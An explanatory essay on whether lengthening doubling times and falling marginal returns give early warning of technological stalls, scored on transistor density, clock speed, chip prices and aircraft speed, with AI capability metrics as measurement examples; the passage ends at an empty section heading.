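# Lengthening doubling times and falling marginal returns as early signals of a technological stall

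## What are the two signals, and what counts as a stall?

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Such runs eventually end, some gradually and some abruptly, and anyone who plans around one would like to know early when it is ending. Chip makers, plant breeders and drug companies have all faced this problem. It now arises in artificial intelligence, where plans for data centres and regulation rest on extrapolated trends.

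Two changes are commonly taken as early warnings of a stall: each doubling takes longer than the last, or each extra unit of research, money or computing power produces less improvement than it used to. Either can occur without the other, though people often call both "diminishing returns".

### Growth rate, doubling time and marginal return

Let y stand for whatever is improving, such as transistors per chip or tonnes of wheat per hectare. Its growth rate is its change over a short period divided by its current level:

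g = (1/y) × dy/dt

This equals the slope of the logarithm of y against time, so with figures for only two dates the estimate is g = (ln y₂ − ln y₁) / (t₂ − t₁). The doubling time is the time y would take to double at its current growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

A quantity growing at 35% a year doubles in about two years, while one growing at 7% takes about ten and one growing at 1% takes about seventy. Halving the growth rate doubles the doubling time, so a lengthening doubling time and a falling growth rate are the same signal in different units.

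The marginal return involves a second quantity, the input x. This might be researchers, dollars or, for an AI model, compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it). The marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of input, dy/dx, or in practice the change in output between two dates divided by the change in input. It can fall while output keeps rising, as in this invented technology:

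| Year | Output | Doubling time | Input | Extra output per extra unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10 | – |
| 10 | 200 | 10 years | 40 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 400 | 10 years | 160 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 800 | 10 years | 640 | 0.8 |

In the table, the marginal return halves every decade while the doubling time stays constant. Output rises with the square root of input, and input quadruples every ten years, so output grows at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the general relation for AI, in which the growth rate of output equals the return to compute multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms. "Return" here means the percentage gain in output from 1% more compute. In the table the return is 0.5 and input grows at about 14% a year, so output grows at 7%.

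By the same relation, the doubling time also lengthens when input grows more slowly. If funders let input grow at only 7% a year, output growth drops to 3.5% and the doubling time stretches to twenty years, even though the technology is no harder to improve than it would otherwise have been. A longer doubling time can therefore reflect a budget decision, and a growing budget can hide a falling marginal return for a long time, but not indefinitely. By year 60, the technology in the table would need about 4,100 times its initial input to sustain its growth, so falling returns threaten growth once funders can no longer pay for the increase or no longer want to.

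### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth is the simplest shape, and most forecasts assume it. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant.

Under linear growth, a quantity y gains the same amount b every year, so its growth rate, b/y, falls as y rises. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but y always doubles again. A lengthening doubling time alone therefore doesn't show that a technology will stop improving.

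The United States economy may have behaved in this way since the Second World War. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. They found that, with its 1947 level set at 1, it rose by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, half as much after forty years, when the level had doubled, and about 1% after sixty. An exponential curve fitted to the years 1947 to 1983 and projected to 2019 ends well above actual productivity. This gap is the "productivity slowdown" that economists have puzzled over for decades. A straight line fitted to the same early years showed no shortfall. The linear model also predicted better for most of the 23 countries in their wider sample, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger.

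In the longer American record, the yearly gain began rising steeply in the 1930s and by 1950 was more than three times its earlier size. Neither the linear nor the exponential model could have predicted this. It also takes years to tell the two models apart. Jones and colleagues calculate that, with growth of 2% a year and random noise of 1%, about ten years pass before the two forecasts differ by two standard deviations.

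The logistic curve, or S-curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population, does come to an end. It starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K. Its growth rate is

g = r(1 − y/K)

where r is the rate at the very beginning. Growth thus declines in exact proportion to the share of the ceiling that the technology has already reached. At a quarter of the ceiling, growth has lost 25% of its first rate and two doublings remain, one from K/4 to K/2 and one from K/2 to K. At half the ceiling it has lost 50% and one doubling remains, which the curve approaches without ever quite completing. A loss of a quarter of the growth rate looks mild, and in a noisy series it may be hard to see at all, yet on this curve it means that the technology will never be more than four times as good as it is now.

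Doubling times lengthen on both the straight line and the S-curve, so an observer cannot use them to tell the two apart. Yearly gains are more informative in principle, because they stay constant on the line but grow until the halfway point of the S-curve and shrink after it. However, the S-curve is almost straight around that halfway point. An analyst with a decade of data from the middle of it could reasonably conclude that growth was linear and would continue indefinitely, when only one doubling was left. Knowing the ceiling independently, from physics or biology, would help, since the growth record alone is often not enough to distinguish the two.

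A sudden stop is even harder to detect early. The quantity grows at a constant rate up to some date and then hardly at all, because it has run into a physical limit, a law or a lack of customers. The doubling time stays constant until then, so it gives no warning. The marginal return still might, if the obstacle raises costs before it slows growth.

### How the choice of scale changes the picture

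All of these shapes depend on the units of y. Suppose an AI system must get every step of a task right, and its error rate per step is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that. Its success rate on a 100-step task over four years is 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The yearly gains are 24, 17 and 10 percentage points, which looks like a slowdown. But the longest task it completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554, with gains that double every year, so on that scale the system is accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, both the error rate and the task length follow a straight line.

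Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out the arithmetic behind this example and applied the idea to real models. They used the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. They computed the lead of the most expensive models over models trained on a fixed budget from a single trend in this measure. The lead keeps widening when measured in task length but eventually closes when measured in success rate on tasks of a fixed length. Marginal returns also depend on the scale used to measure them. Under a standard formula relating a model's error to its training compute, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. Returns therefore diminish steeply in percentage points of success once the success rate is high, but they are constant in halvings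 of error per ninetyfold increase in compute.

Fogelson and colleagues say that whether to measure progress by success rate or task length depends on what the user values. An engineer who checks code at fixed intervals cares about the success rate, while one who wants to hand over ever longer jobs cares about the length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI output on thousands of labour-market tasks, uses the change in success rates as its preferred measure of speed, though it also reports task lengths and estimates that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. It found rapid progress by either measure.

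*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have been a larger advance than all the previous history of computing. The essay concludes that no available scale measures the size of an advance in general capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly treats a benchmark score as evidence of which model is better, but as little evidence of how much better it is. This argument is persuasive for general capability but less so for quantities that matter in their own right, such as kilometres per hour or new drugs per year, because doubling them has a definite meaning however much one values the result.

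Percentage growth also makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Celsius has none, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each AI model from many benchmarks, has no true zero either. GPT-5's score changed from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the units. A doubling time for the ECI would therefore be meaningless, and its growth has to be measured in points per year instead.

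### Stall, slowdown and the scoring rule

From here on, a stall means that a technology's growth stays below a quarter of its earlier long-run rate for ten years or three earlier doubling times, whichever is shorter. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate that does not meet that definition. A technology that used to double every two years has stalled if it grows less than about 9% a year, which is a doubling time of more than eight years, for six years in a row. One that used to double every ten years has stalled if it grows less than about 1.7% a year for ten years.

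The cut-off of a quarter is a convention, but the threshold needs to be strict. If a stall meant growth at, say, 80% of its old rate, a lengthening doubling time would "predict" stalls almost by definition, because the warning and the event would be the same thing. A drawback of the rule is that even perfectly steady linear growth eventually counts as a stall, because its rate falls below a quarter of the first rate once the level has quadrupled. For American productivity, that point lies 120 years after 1947. Growth of about 1% a year after sixty years, against 2.5% at the start, counts as a slowdown rather than a stall.

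The date at which a trend changes slope is called a breakpoint. To find one, an analyst fits a single straight line to the data, then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying many dates for it. The analyst accepts the two lines only if they reduce the errors by more than a set penalty for the added complexity, commonly the one in the Bayesian information criterion.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an example of an increase in slope, with the best ECI score rising 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The scale has to be chosen before testing for such a change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took logarithms of METR's time horizons before fitting any lines. On raw minutes, two lines would have fitted better than one even if growth were perfectly exponential, because an exponential curve bends upwards everywhere. Conversely, the logarithm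 of a straight line bends downwards everywhere, so a breakpoint fitted to it will date a slowdown to a year in which the trend didn't change.

A signal fires when the data available at the time show a doubling time clearly longer, or a marginal return clearly lower, than over the earlier long run. The signal is a hit if a stall follows and a false alarm if none does. A stall with no signal before it is a miss, and continued growth with no signal is a correct all-clear. For American productivity, the doubling-time signal was a false alarm because it fired and no stall followed.

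Economists have long judged warnings of financial trouble in this way. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart treated an indicator that crossed a threshold as a warning of a crisis within 24 months, and chose the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. Technologies' doubling times range from months to decades, so no single window would suit them all, and a signal that hasn't been followed by a stall is only a false alarm so far. Cases without a stall are the hardest to collect, because few people write about a technology that simply kept growing. They are still needed, because a signal that fired constantly would have a perfect record in a sample made up only of stalls.

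A hit is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and has enough data behind it to be credible. Lead time runs from the date an observer could first have detected the signal to the start of the stall. Detection can come years after the breakpoint because it takes time to distinguish a new slope from noise. On a logistic curve, which serves as a benchmark, the proportional growth rate falls to three quarters of its initial value at K/4 and to one quarter at 3K/4. The time between these points is ln 9 / r, or about 3.2 of the original doubling times. For a technology that once doubled every two years, an observer who could detect the 25% loss immediately would have a little over six years' warning.

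## Did lengthening doubling times give warning in transistor scaling?

"Transistor scaling" covers several quantities that improved together for decades and then diverged, chiefly the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon, processor clock speed and the cost of each transistor. Clock speed stopped rising around 2004, while density is still rising, so how well lengthening doubling times warned of a stall depends on which quantity is tracked.

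### Moore's revision of 1975

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild when he made the original forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper until defects spoil too many chips, so at any time a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

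The forecast held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined whether the growth could continue. He attributed the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness" in design, mostly from wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking. But the best memory chips of 1975 had almost no wasted space left, and he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

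His figures support this. Without the gains from cleverness, the increase since 1959 would have been 640-fold, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years, one every 1.7 years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, so part of the slowdown came from a change in the product mix.

The growth rate of the component count was about to halve, but density alone doubled about 17 more times by 2014. An observer who had only the component count and assumed an S-curve would have expected just one more doubling, because growth on a logistic curve falls to half its initial rate when one doubling remains. Moore avoided this mistake because he knew which of the three causes of growth was running out.

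### Density since 1971

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) contains the best dated record of the following decades. It reports how long Intel took to make the smallest feature on its processors 30% narrower. Cutting a component's length and width by 30% roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so each step roughly doubles the density.

| Period | Years per doubling | Growth rate per year |
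|---|---|---|
| 1971–1994 | 2.9 | 24% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 2004–2014 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 2015, Intel's own estimate | 2.5 | 28% |

The 32-fold gain that Moore attributed to finer lines between 1959 and 1975 equals one doubling every 3.2 years, close to the 2.9 years in the first row. The shrinking of components therefore didn't slow in 1975; only the extra gain from better layouts ended. Shrinking sped up in the mid-1990s, in one of several pulses in the growth of Intel's chip density. It kept the faster pace for twenty years, though each doubling took ever more researchers.

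From 1969 to 2014, the area of a component fell about 400,000-fold, so density doubled every 2.4 years on average. Given that long-run rate, density counts as stalled if its doubling time stays above 9.7 years for a little over seven years.

The warning came in 2015, when Intel's chief executive acknowledged that the company could no longer keep to a two-year cycle and was now closer to two and a half. Intel's 14 nm chips had come out late in 2014, behind schedule. (Such names label a generation of manufacturing process, or "node", and no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.) The next generation, 10 nm, was delayed much longer, from 2016 to 2019, when it reached volume production. It fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimetre, an unusually large increase, so the five years between the two generations amount to a doubling time of about 3.5 years.

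Pat Gelsinger, who later ran Intel, put the recent doubling time at about three years rather than two, as Sims reports in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*. He also hoped to go from 100 billion transistors per package to a trillion by 2030, which would restore a doubling time of roughly two years. But a package can hold several chips, side by side or stacked, so that target could be met with no gain in transistor density.

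While Intel struggled, the lead in density passed to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Apple and Nvidia. TSMC publishes the expected density gain for a typical chip, which it assumes is 50% logic (the circuits that calculate), 30% SRAM (the fast memory built into a processor) and 20% analog circuits. The table below chains these gains together, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* and, for the planned A14 process, from 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

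| TSMC process | Volume production | Density of a typical chip (N5 = 1) | Area of one SRAM cell, µm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.30 | 0.021 |
| N2 | 2025 | 1.50 | 0.0175 or 0.021 |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | 1.79 | below 0.017 |

Tom's Hardware lists the 1.30 as N3E's density gain over N3, the first version of the 3 nm process, but the comparison is almost certainly with N5. N3E has larger memory cells than N3, so it is very unlikely to be 30% denser.

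On these figures, the density of a typical chip grew by half in about five and a half years, a doubling time of 9.5 years. If A14 arrives on time in 2028 with its promised 20% increase in density, the doubling time over the full eight years will also be about 9.5 years, just under the limit of 9.7. A one-year delay would push the doubling time above that limit.

SRAM is mainly responsible. Each SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors. According to 凤凰网's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), TSMC's densest cell has stayed near 0.021 µm² from N5 through N2, though Tom's Hardware had earlier given 0.0175 µm² for N2. SemiWiki points out that TSMC's paper on N2 didn't disclose the cell size, only the density of whole memory arrays, which also contain supporting circuits. The disagreement over cell size hardly affects the result. Array density rose from about 32 to 38 megabits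 per square millimetre between N5 and N2, and at that rate it would take about 21 years to double.

There was little warning before the SRAM cell stopped shrinking. Its area fell from 0.027 µm² at 7 nm to 0.021 µm² at N5, which raised density by 29%, whereas a full step would have doubled it. That was a clear signal, but N5 was also the last process to shrink the cell, so the signal and the start of the stall came in the same year.

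Logic density has improved more. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for the densest logic on N2, against 238 million for Intel's 18A process and 231 million for Samsung's SF2, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. The size of the improvement since 2020 depends on N5's density, which is disputed. Analysts used to estimate it at 171 million, but Apple's first N5 phone chip averaged only 134 million over its whole area, up from 90 million in its predecessor, as Tom's Hardware's *Apple A14 Bionic revealed* reports. Density therefore rose by a factor of 1.49 between the two chips, compared with the 1.8 TSMC had advertised.

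SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* attributed the chip's shortfall from 171 million to SRAM. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* replied that no N5 chip from any designer had come near 171 million and that the figure was wrong. This seems the better explanation, since the average density of earlier phone chips had closely tracked their calculated logic density. The doubling time for logic density since N5 is about 4.5 years if N5 was near 134 million, and 6.3 years if it was at 171 million. The latest step is slower than either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* reports that logic density is at most 20% higher on N2 than on N3E two years earlier, which implies a doubling time of at least 7.6 years.

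Transistor density has therefore slowed but not stalled. That conclusion is fairly safe for logic but marginal for a typical chip, where it depends on the baseline. Against the textbook two-year doubling, for which the limit is eight years, chip density would already count as stalled. SRAM has effectively stalled, though it won't formally count as stalled until the seven years end in 2027. Its next real shrink is due in 2028.

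People in the industry disagree about what comes next. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl", but they also describe new transistor designs and wiring metals that could help over the next decade. The Belgian research centre imec has a roadmap of new processes up to 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*), but roadmaps can slip, as Intel's did when its 10 nm process arrived three years late.

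### The clock-speed stop

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. The table lists the fastest Intel desktop processor on sale at the end of each year.

| End of year | Fastest processor | Clock speed | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Pentium | 100 MHz | – |
| 1996 | Pentium | 200 MHz | 2.0 years |
| 1998 | Pentium II | 450 MHz | 1.7 years |
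| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 MHz | 1.2 years |
| 2002 | Pentium 4 | 3,060 MHz | 1.9 years |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 MHz | 6.4 years |

From 1994 to 2002 clock speed doubled every 1.6 years on average. The doubling time lengthened after 2000, from 1.2 years to 1.9, but only because clock speed had grown exceptionally fast in the preceding two years, and it was still shorter than in the mid-1990s. Nobody looking at these numbers at the end of 2002 had reason to expect a stop. The first abnormal year was 2003, when the top speed rose by only 5%, to 3.2 GHz. In 2004 it rose by 19%, which could have looked like a recovery, but that October Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz model.

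Clock speeds have risen slowly since 2004. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) lists a maximum of 4.93 GHz for Apple's A20 Pro, a phone chip released in September 2026. That is 30% higher than the speed of Intel's fastest chip in 2004. A few desktop chips exceed 6 GHz in short bursts, but even counting those, the doubling time since 2004 is about thirty years.

Chip speed stalled because of heat. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area, and for decades chip makers could raise the speed with each generation without overheating the chip. This benefit faded as components approached limits on the energy needed to switch them. Power consumption rose gradually, but speed kept doubling on schedule. This was close to a sudden stop, in which the growth record gives no warning, so it counts as a miss. Treating the single slow year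 of 2003 as a warning would be generous, and would give a lead time of about a year.

Performance took a different course, because Intel began putting several processor cores on each chip. Byrne and colleagues tracked scores on SPEC, a standard set of computing tasks. Scores rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which gives doubling times of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.7 years. The 29% figure includes the full benefit of multiple cores, so it overstates the gains for programs that can use only one. Doubling times had clearly lengthened by 2004, but growth from then to 2013 was still about half the 1990s rate. That is well above the quarter that marks a stall, so the longer doubling times were a false alarm for performance.

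### A stall that came from the price index

Official statistics showed a much worse slowdown. In the US Producer Price Index, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. At face value, these figures mean that the time needed for a dollar to buy twice as much processor rose from about one year to eleven. Under the scoring rule, that would count as a stall with clear advance warning.

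Byrne and colleagues traced most of it to the way the index works. The index follows the price of each existing model from one period to the next, which captured progress as long as Intel marked down its old chips whenever better ones appeared. Intel did this within a year for every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of later ones. If an old chip keeps its price and a new one offers 30% more performance for the same money, buyers are better off, but the index doesn't change.

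Their alternative compares chips across adjacent years to estimate how much the price of a given level of performance has changed, using only prices from early in each chip's life. On this measure, prices fell 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% from 2004 to 2009 and 42% from 2009 to 2013, with no slowdown. They also considered whether rising manufacturing costs could have kept quality-adjusted prices flat. If they had, new, better chips would have cost more than old ones, but the average launch price fell by 11% a year.

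Measuring quality by technical specifications instead of performance made the slowdown reappear, with declines of only 14% a year after 2009. Clock speed weighed heavily among those specifications, so its stall made the whole product appear to have stalled.

The corrected estimate is also uncertain, because Intel published list prices, not what large customers paid. A version that uses prices from the whole life of each chip gives a decline of 27% a year after 2009, so some of the slowdown may have been real, though much smaller than the official figure of 6% a year implies. Prices also reflect profit margins, and Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel had already warned against inferring the pace of chip technology from price movements, even over fairly long periods.

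### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it, so it keeps falling only if density rises faster than the cost of processing the silicon. G. Dan Hutcheson is an industry analyst who describes himself as a champion of Moore's law for more than forty years. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the process has become so complex that the cost per unit area of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, is now rising faster than density. He expects designers to keep shrinking transistors for the value it adds, but no longer to save money.

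In an earlier piece, *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson uses a general inflation rate of 4% a year, which compounds to 8.2% over two years. If density rises by only 7% in that time, each transistor costs about 1% more, not counting the cost of extra processing steps. The 7% figure is realistic because TSMC expects its A16 process to be 7% to 10% denser than the preceding version of N2.

Gelsinger's figures offer a check on Hutcheson's claim. He said that the cost of a chip factory had doubled in seven or eight years, from about $10 billion to $20 billion. If density doubled every three years, as he also said, it would have risen more than fivefold in that time, and the factory cost per transistor would still have fallen steeply. At TSMC's recent pace of 9.5 years per doubling, density would have risen only about 1.7-fold, and the factory cost per transistor would have gone up. Hutcheson's claim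 is therefore plausible for the newest processes, but only if density growth has slowed as much as TSMC's figures suggest.

The date of the change is less clear. TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* reports a claim that costs had stopped falling a decade earlier. Recent price rises don't settle the date. TSMC plans to charge up to 10% more from 2027, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, but strong demand for AI chips may be raising its prices faster than its costs. Without a dated series of actual costs, nobody can say how far ahead of the stall the signal could have been detected.

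### Scores

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1 year | about 2 years | 1975 | No | False alarm | – |
| Logic density | 2.4 years | 4.5 to 7.6 years | 2015 | No | False alarm so far | – |
| Density of a typical chip | 2.4 years | 9.5 years | 2015 | No, narrowly | False alarm so far | About 5 years if it becomes a stall |
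| SRAM density | 2.4 years | over 20 years | 2020 | Yes, from 2020 (formally in 2027) | Hit | About zero |
| Clock speed | 1.6 years | about 30 years | Not before 2003 | Yes, from 2004 | Miss | At most 1 year |
| Processor performance, to 2013 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 2004 | No | False alarm | – |
| Cost per transistor | No dated series | No dated series | Unknown | Probably | Not scored | Unknown |

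The table's rows are not independent, because they all come from one industry and a typical chip's density combines logic and SRAM density. The table leaves out the official price index because the stall it showed was mostly measurement error.

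## Did aircraft speed slow down before it stopped rising around 1970?

Like processor clock speed, aircraft speed stopped rising without its growth slowing first. Airliners reached roughly their present speed in 1959. The official speed record had reached 94% of its present level by 1965, at the end of the decade in which it rose fastest. The attempt to make supersonic flight routine ended later, around 1970.

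### Airliner cruise speed

Harris's *Technological Change in Transport* (1979) gives the first five speeds in the table below. The last three are converted from Mach numbers (multiples of the speed of sound) at 660 mph, roughly the speed of sound at cruising altitude. Ammous's *Slowdown* (2017) lists Mach 2.04 for the supersonic airliner Concorde and Mach 0.85 for the Airbus A380.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruise speed, mph | Doubling time since previous row |
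|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Trimotor | 1926 | 120 | – |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 180 | 17 years |
| Lockheed Constellation | 1946 | 310 | 13 years |
| Douglas DC-6B | 1951 | 315 | 217 years |
| Boeing 707-320 | 1959 | 545 | 10 years |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | about 555 | about 400 years |
| Concorde | 1976 | about 1,350 | 13 years, from the 707 |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | about 560 | over 1,000 years, from the 707 |

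From 1926 to 1959, cruise speed grew by 4.6% a year, doubling every 15 years. Cruise speed therefore counts as stalled if it grows at less than a quarter of that rate, about 1.15% a year, for ten years. Excluding Concorde, it has grown by about 0.06% a year since 1959.

The IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, part of the UN climate panel's report on aviation, gives rounder figures with the same result. Propeller aircraft went from about 100 to 300 knots (115 to 345 mph) in 20 years, the first jets cruised at about 450 knots, and most later ones at about 500. Even if the gain from 450 to 500 knots had come in ten years, growth would have been only 1.05% a year.

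The only clear slowdown before 1959 did not signal a lasting stall. Speed hardly rose between 1946 and 1951 because propellers were close to a limit that engineers had foreseen, but within eight years jets were cruising 73% faster. Harris lists one aircraft per step, so the choice of models may exaggerate the pause. The doubling time was back to normal by 1959, after which growth stopped.

Concorde was an exception to this stall, but it carried few passengers. British Airways and Air France each flew seven Concordes and retired them in 2003, leaving the fastest airliners cruising at about the speed of the 707 again. To save fuel, airlines now usually fly at Mach 0.78 to 0.82, slightly slower than the 707. Ammous found that scheduled flights on the ten busiest US routes took 18% longer in 2017 than around 1970, though congested airports account for part of the increase.

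Anyone who tracked the average speed of flights, rather than the speed of the fastest model, would have noticed the stop late. At Canada's two largest airlines, jets made up 2% of flying hours in 1960, 78% in 1970 and 100% in 1975, so average speed probably kept rising for about fifteen years after 1959.

Carrying capacity kept growing too, as processor performance did after clock speed stalled. Harris puts the output of a 707 at 250 million seat-miles a year, compared with 1.8 million for the Trimotor, so output doubled every 4.6 years. A 747 flew little faster and for about as many hours, but it could carry up to about 500 people, compared with 144 on the 707. At full capacity, a 747 would produce about 870 million seat-miles a year, a doubling time of about six years from the 707 to the 747.

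### The speed record

Official speed records cover crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from 1955 to 1965. The faster growth began in March 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, reached 1,132 mph. That was 310 mph above the previous record, a gain that would have taken 19 years at the earlier rate.

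| Period | Record at start and end, mph | Gain per year, mph | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 15 | 3.0 years |
| 1913–1923 | 127 to 267 | 14 | 9.4 years |
| 1923–1934 | 267 to 441 | 16 | 15 years |
| 1934–1945 | 441 to 606 | 15 | 24 years |
| 1945–1955 | 606 to 822 | 22 | 22 years |
| 1955–1965 | 822 to 2,070 | 129 | 7.3 years |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 11 | 135 years |

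Aircraft speed rose by nearly the same amount each year for almost forty years, so its doubling time lengthened. The doubling time had tripled by 1923 and was about seven times its initial length by 1955. An observer in 1923 who took the longer doubling time as a sign of a coming stall would have waited more than forty years for one. By 1965 the signal had disappeared, because the latest doubling time, 7.3 years, was shorter than the average of 9.2 years since 1906.

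The official figures also include a misleading pause from April 1939 to November 1945, when the record stayed at 469 mph because nobody ratified new ones during the war. Aircraft kept getting faster in that period, and a German rocket plane secretly reached 624 mph in 1941.

The real stall began in 1965. The speed record rose by 0.5% a year over the next eleven years, well under the limit of 1.9%, and has not risen since. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet that first flew in 1964, set the current record in July 1976. It beat the previous record by 123 mph, but that record belonged to the YF-12A, a fighter version of the same design, so the gain did not come from a new generation of aircraft. The rocket-powered X-15 flew much faster, at 4,520 mph, but it doesn't count here because a bomber carried it into the air.

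### Why speed stopped rising

Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Air accelerates as it passes over the wing, so part of the flow becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still below Mach 1. The resulting shock waves carry energy away. According to Harris, aerodynamic efficiency drops sharply between Mach 0.8 and 1.3. Engines become more efficient at higher speeds, and by Mach 2 overall efficiency is again close to its level at Mach 0.8.

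Designers could therefore make airliners larger in small steps, but to make them faster they had to jump from Mach 0.8 to about Mach 2, where heat becomes a problem. Aluminium weakens sharply at the temperatures reached above Mach 1.7, so an aircraft much faster than Concorde needs titanium or steel.

Physics explains why airliners levelled off just below the speed of sound, but large aircraft could sustain supersonic flight, as the B-58 bomber had shown in the 1950s. Economics better explains why supersonic airliners failed. Concorde cost £1,096 million to develop. It burned so much fuel that it could carry only 120 to 130 passengers and fly no farther than across the Atlantic, while airlines were turning to cheap mass travel.

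Engine development favoured subsonic flight as well. A turbofan saves fuel by pushing a large mass of air backwards fairly slowly, but its wide fan causes heavy drag at supersonic speeds. The high-bypass turbofans of the 1970s were about 20% more fuel-efficient than the first generation. Rising oil prices then made that saving more valuable and hit supersonic aircraft hardest.

Ammous doubts that economics was decisive and blames government control of the industry. Airlines had placed more than 100 orders for Concorde, and Virgin tried to buy the fleet when it retired. But Harris describes the American airlines' commitments as options, and only the two airlines already bound by contract bought the aircraft. Supersonic flight also remained legal over the oceans, yet no private manufacturer brought out a competitor in the following decades.

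The speed record depended on air forces, which lost interest in going faster. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes how the White House cut the Mach 3 B-70 bomber program to a prototype in 1959, as missiles took over the bomber's job. A year later a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, which could fly as high as the B-70. Congress repeatedly voted money for a fleet of fighters based on the YF-12A, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to spend it. Designers of later fighters gave up top speed for agility and electronics.

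Regulation came last, in 1973, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, the thunder-like noise people hear when an aircraft's shock waves reach the ground. The chairman of American Airlines had already pointed out that one midnight supersonic flight from New York to California would wake ten million people. The ban probably prolonged the plateau by closing transcontinental routes to supersonic airliners, but it can't have started it, because airliners had stopped getting faster fourteen years earlier.

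Someone looking ahead in 1965 could have known about the drag, the heat, the B-70's fate and the public anger that test flights were provoking. The importance of the oil price was harder to foresee, because the price had been steady since 1947. Invention & Technology notes that even in 1970 neither supporters nor opponents of supersonic airliners saw how much it would matter. None of this showed in the speed curves. The speed record had never risen faster, and the six flat years for airliners resembled the earlier pause before the first jets.

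### A forecast that failed

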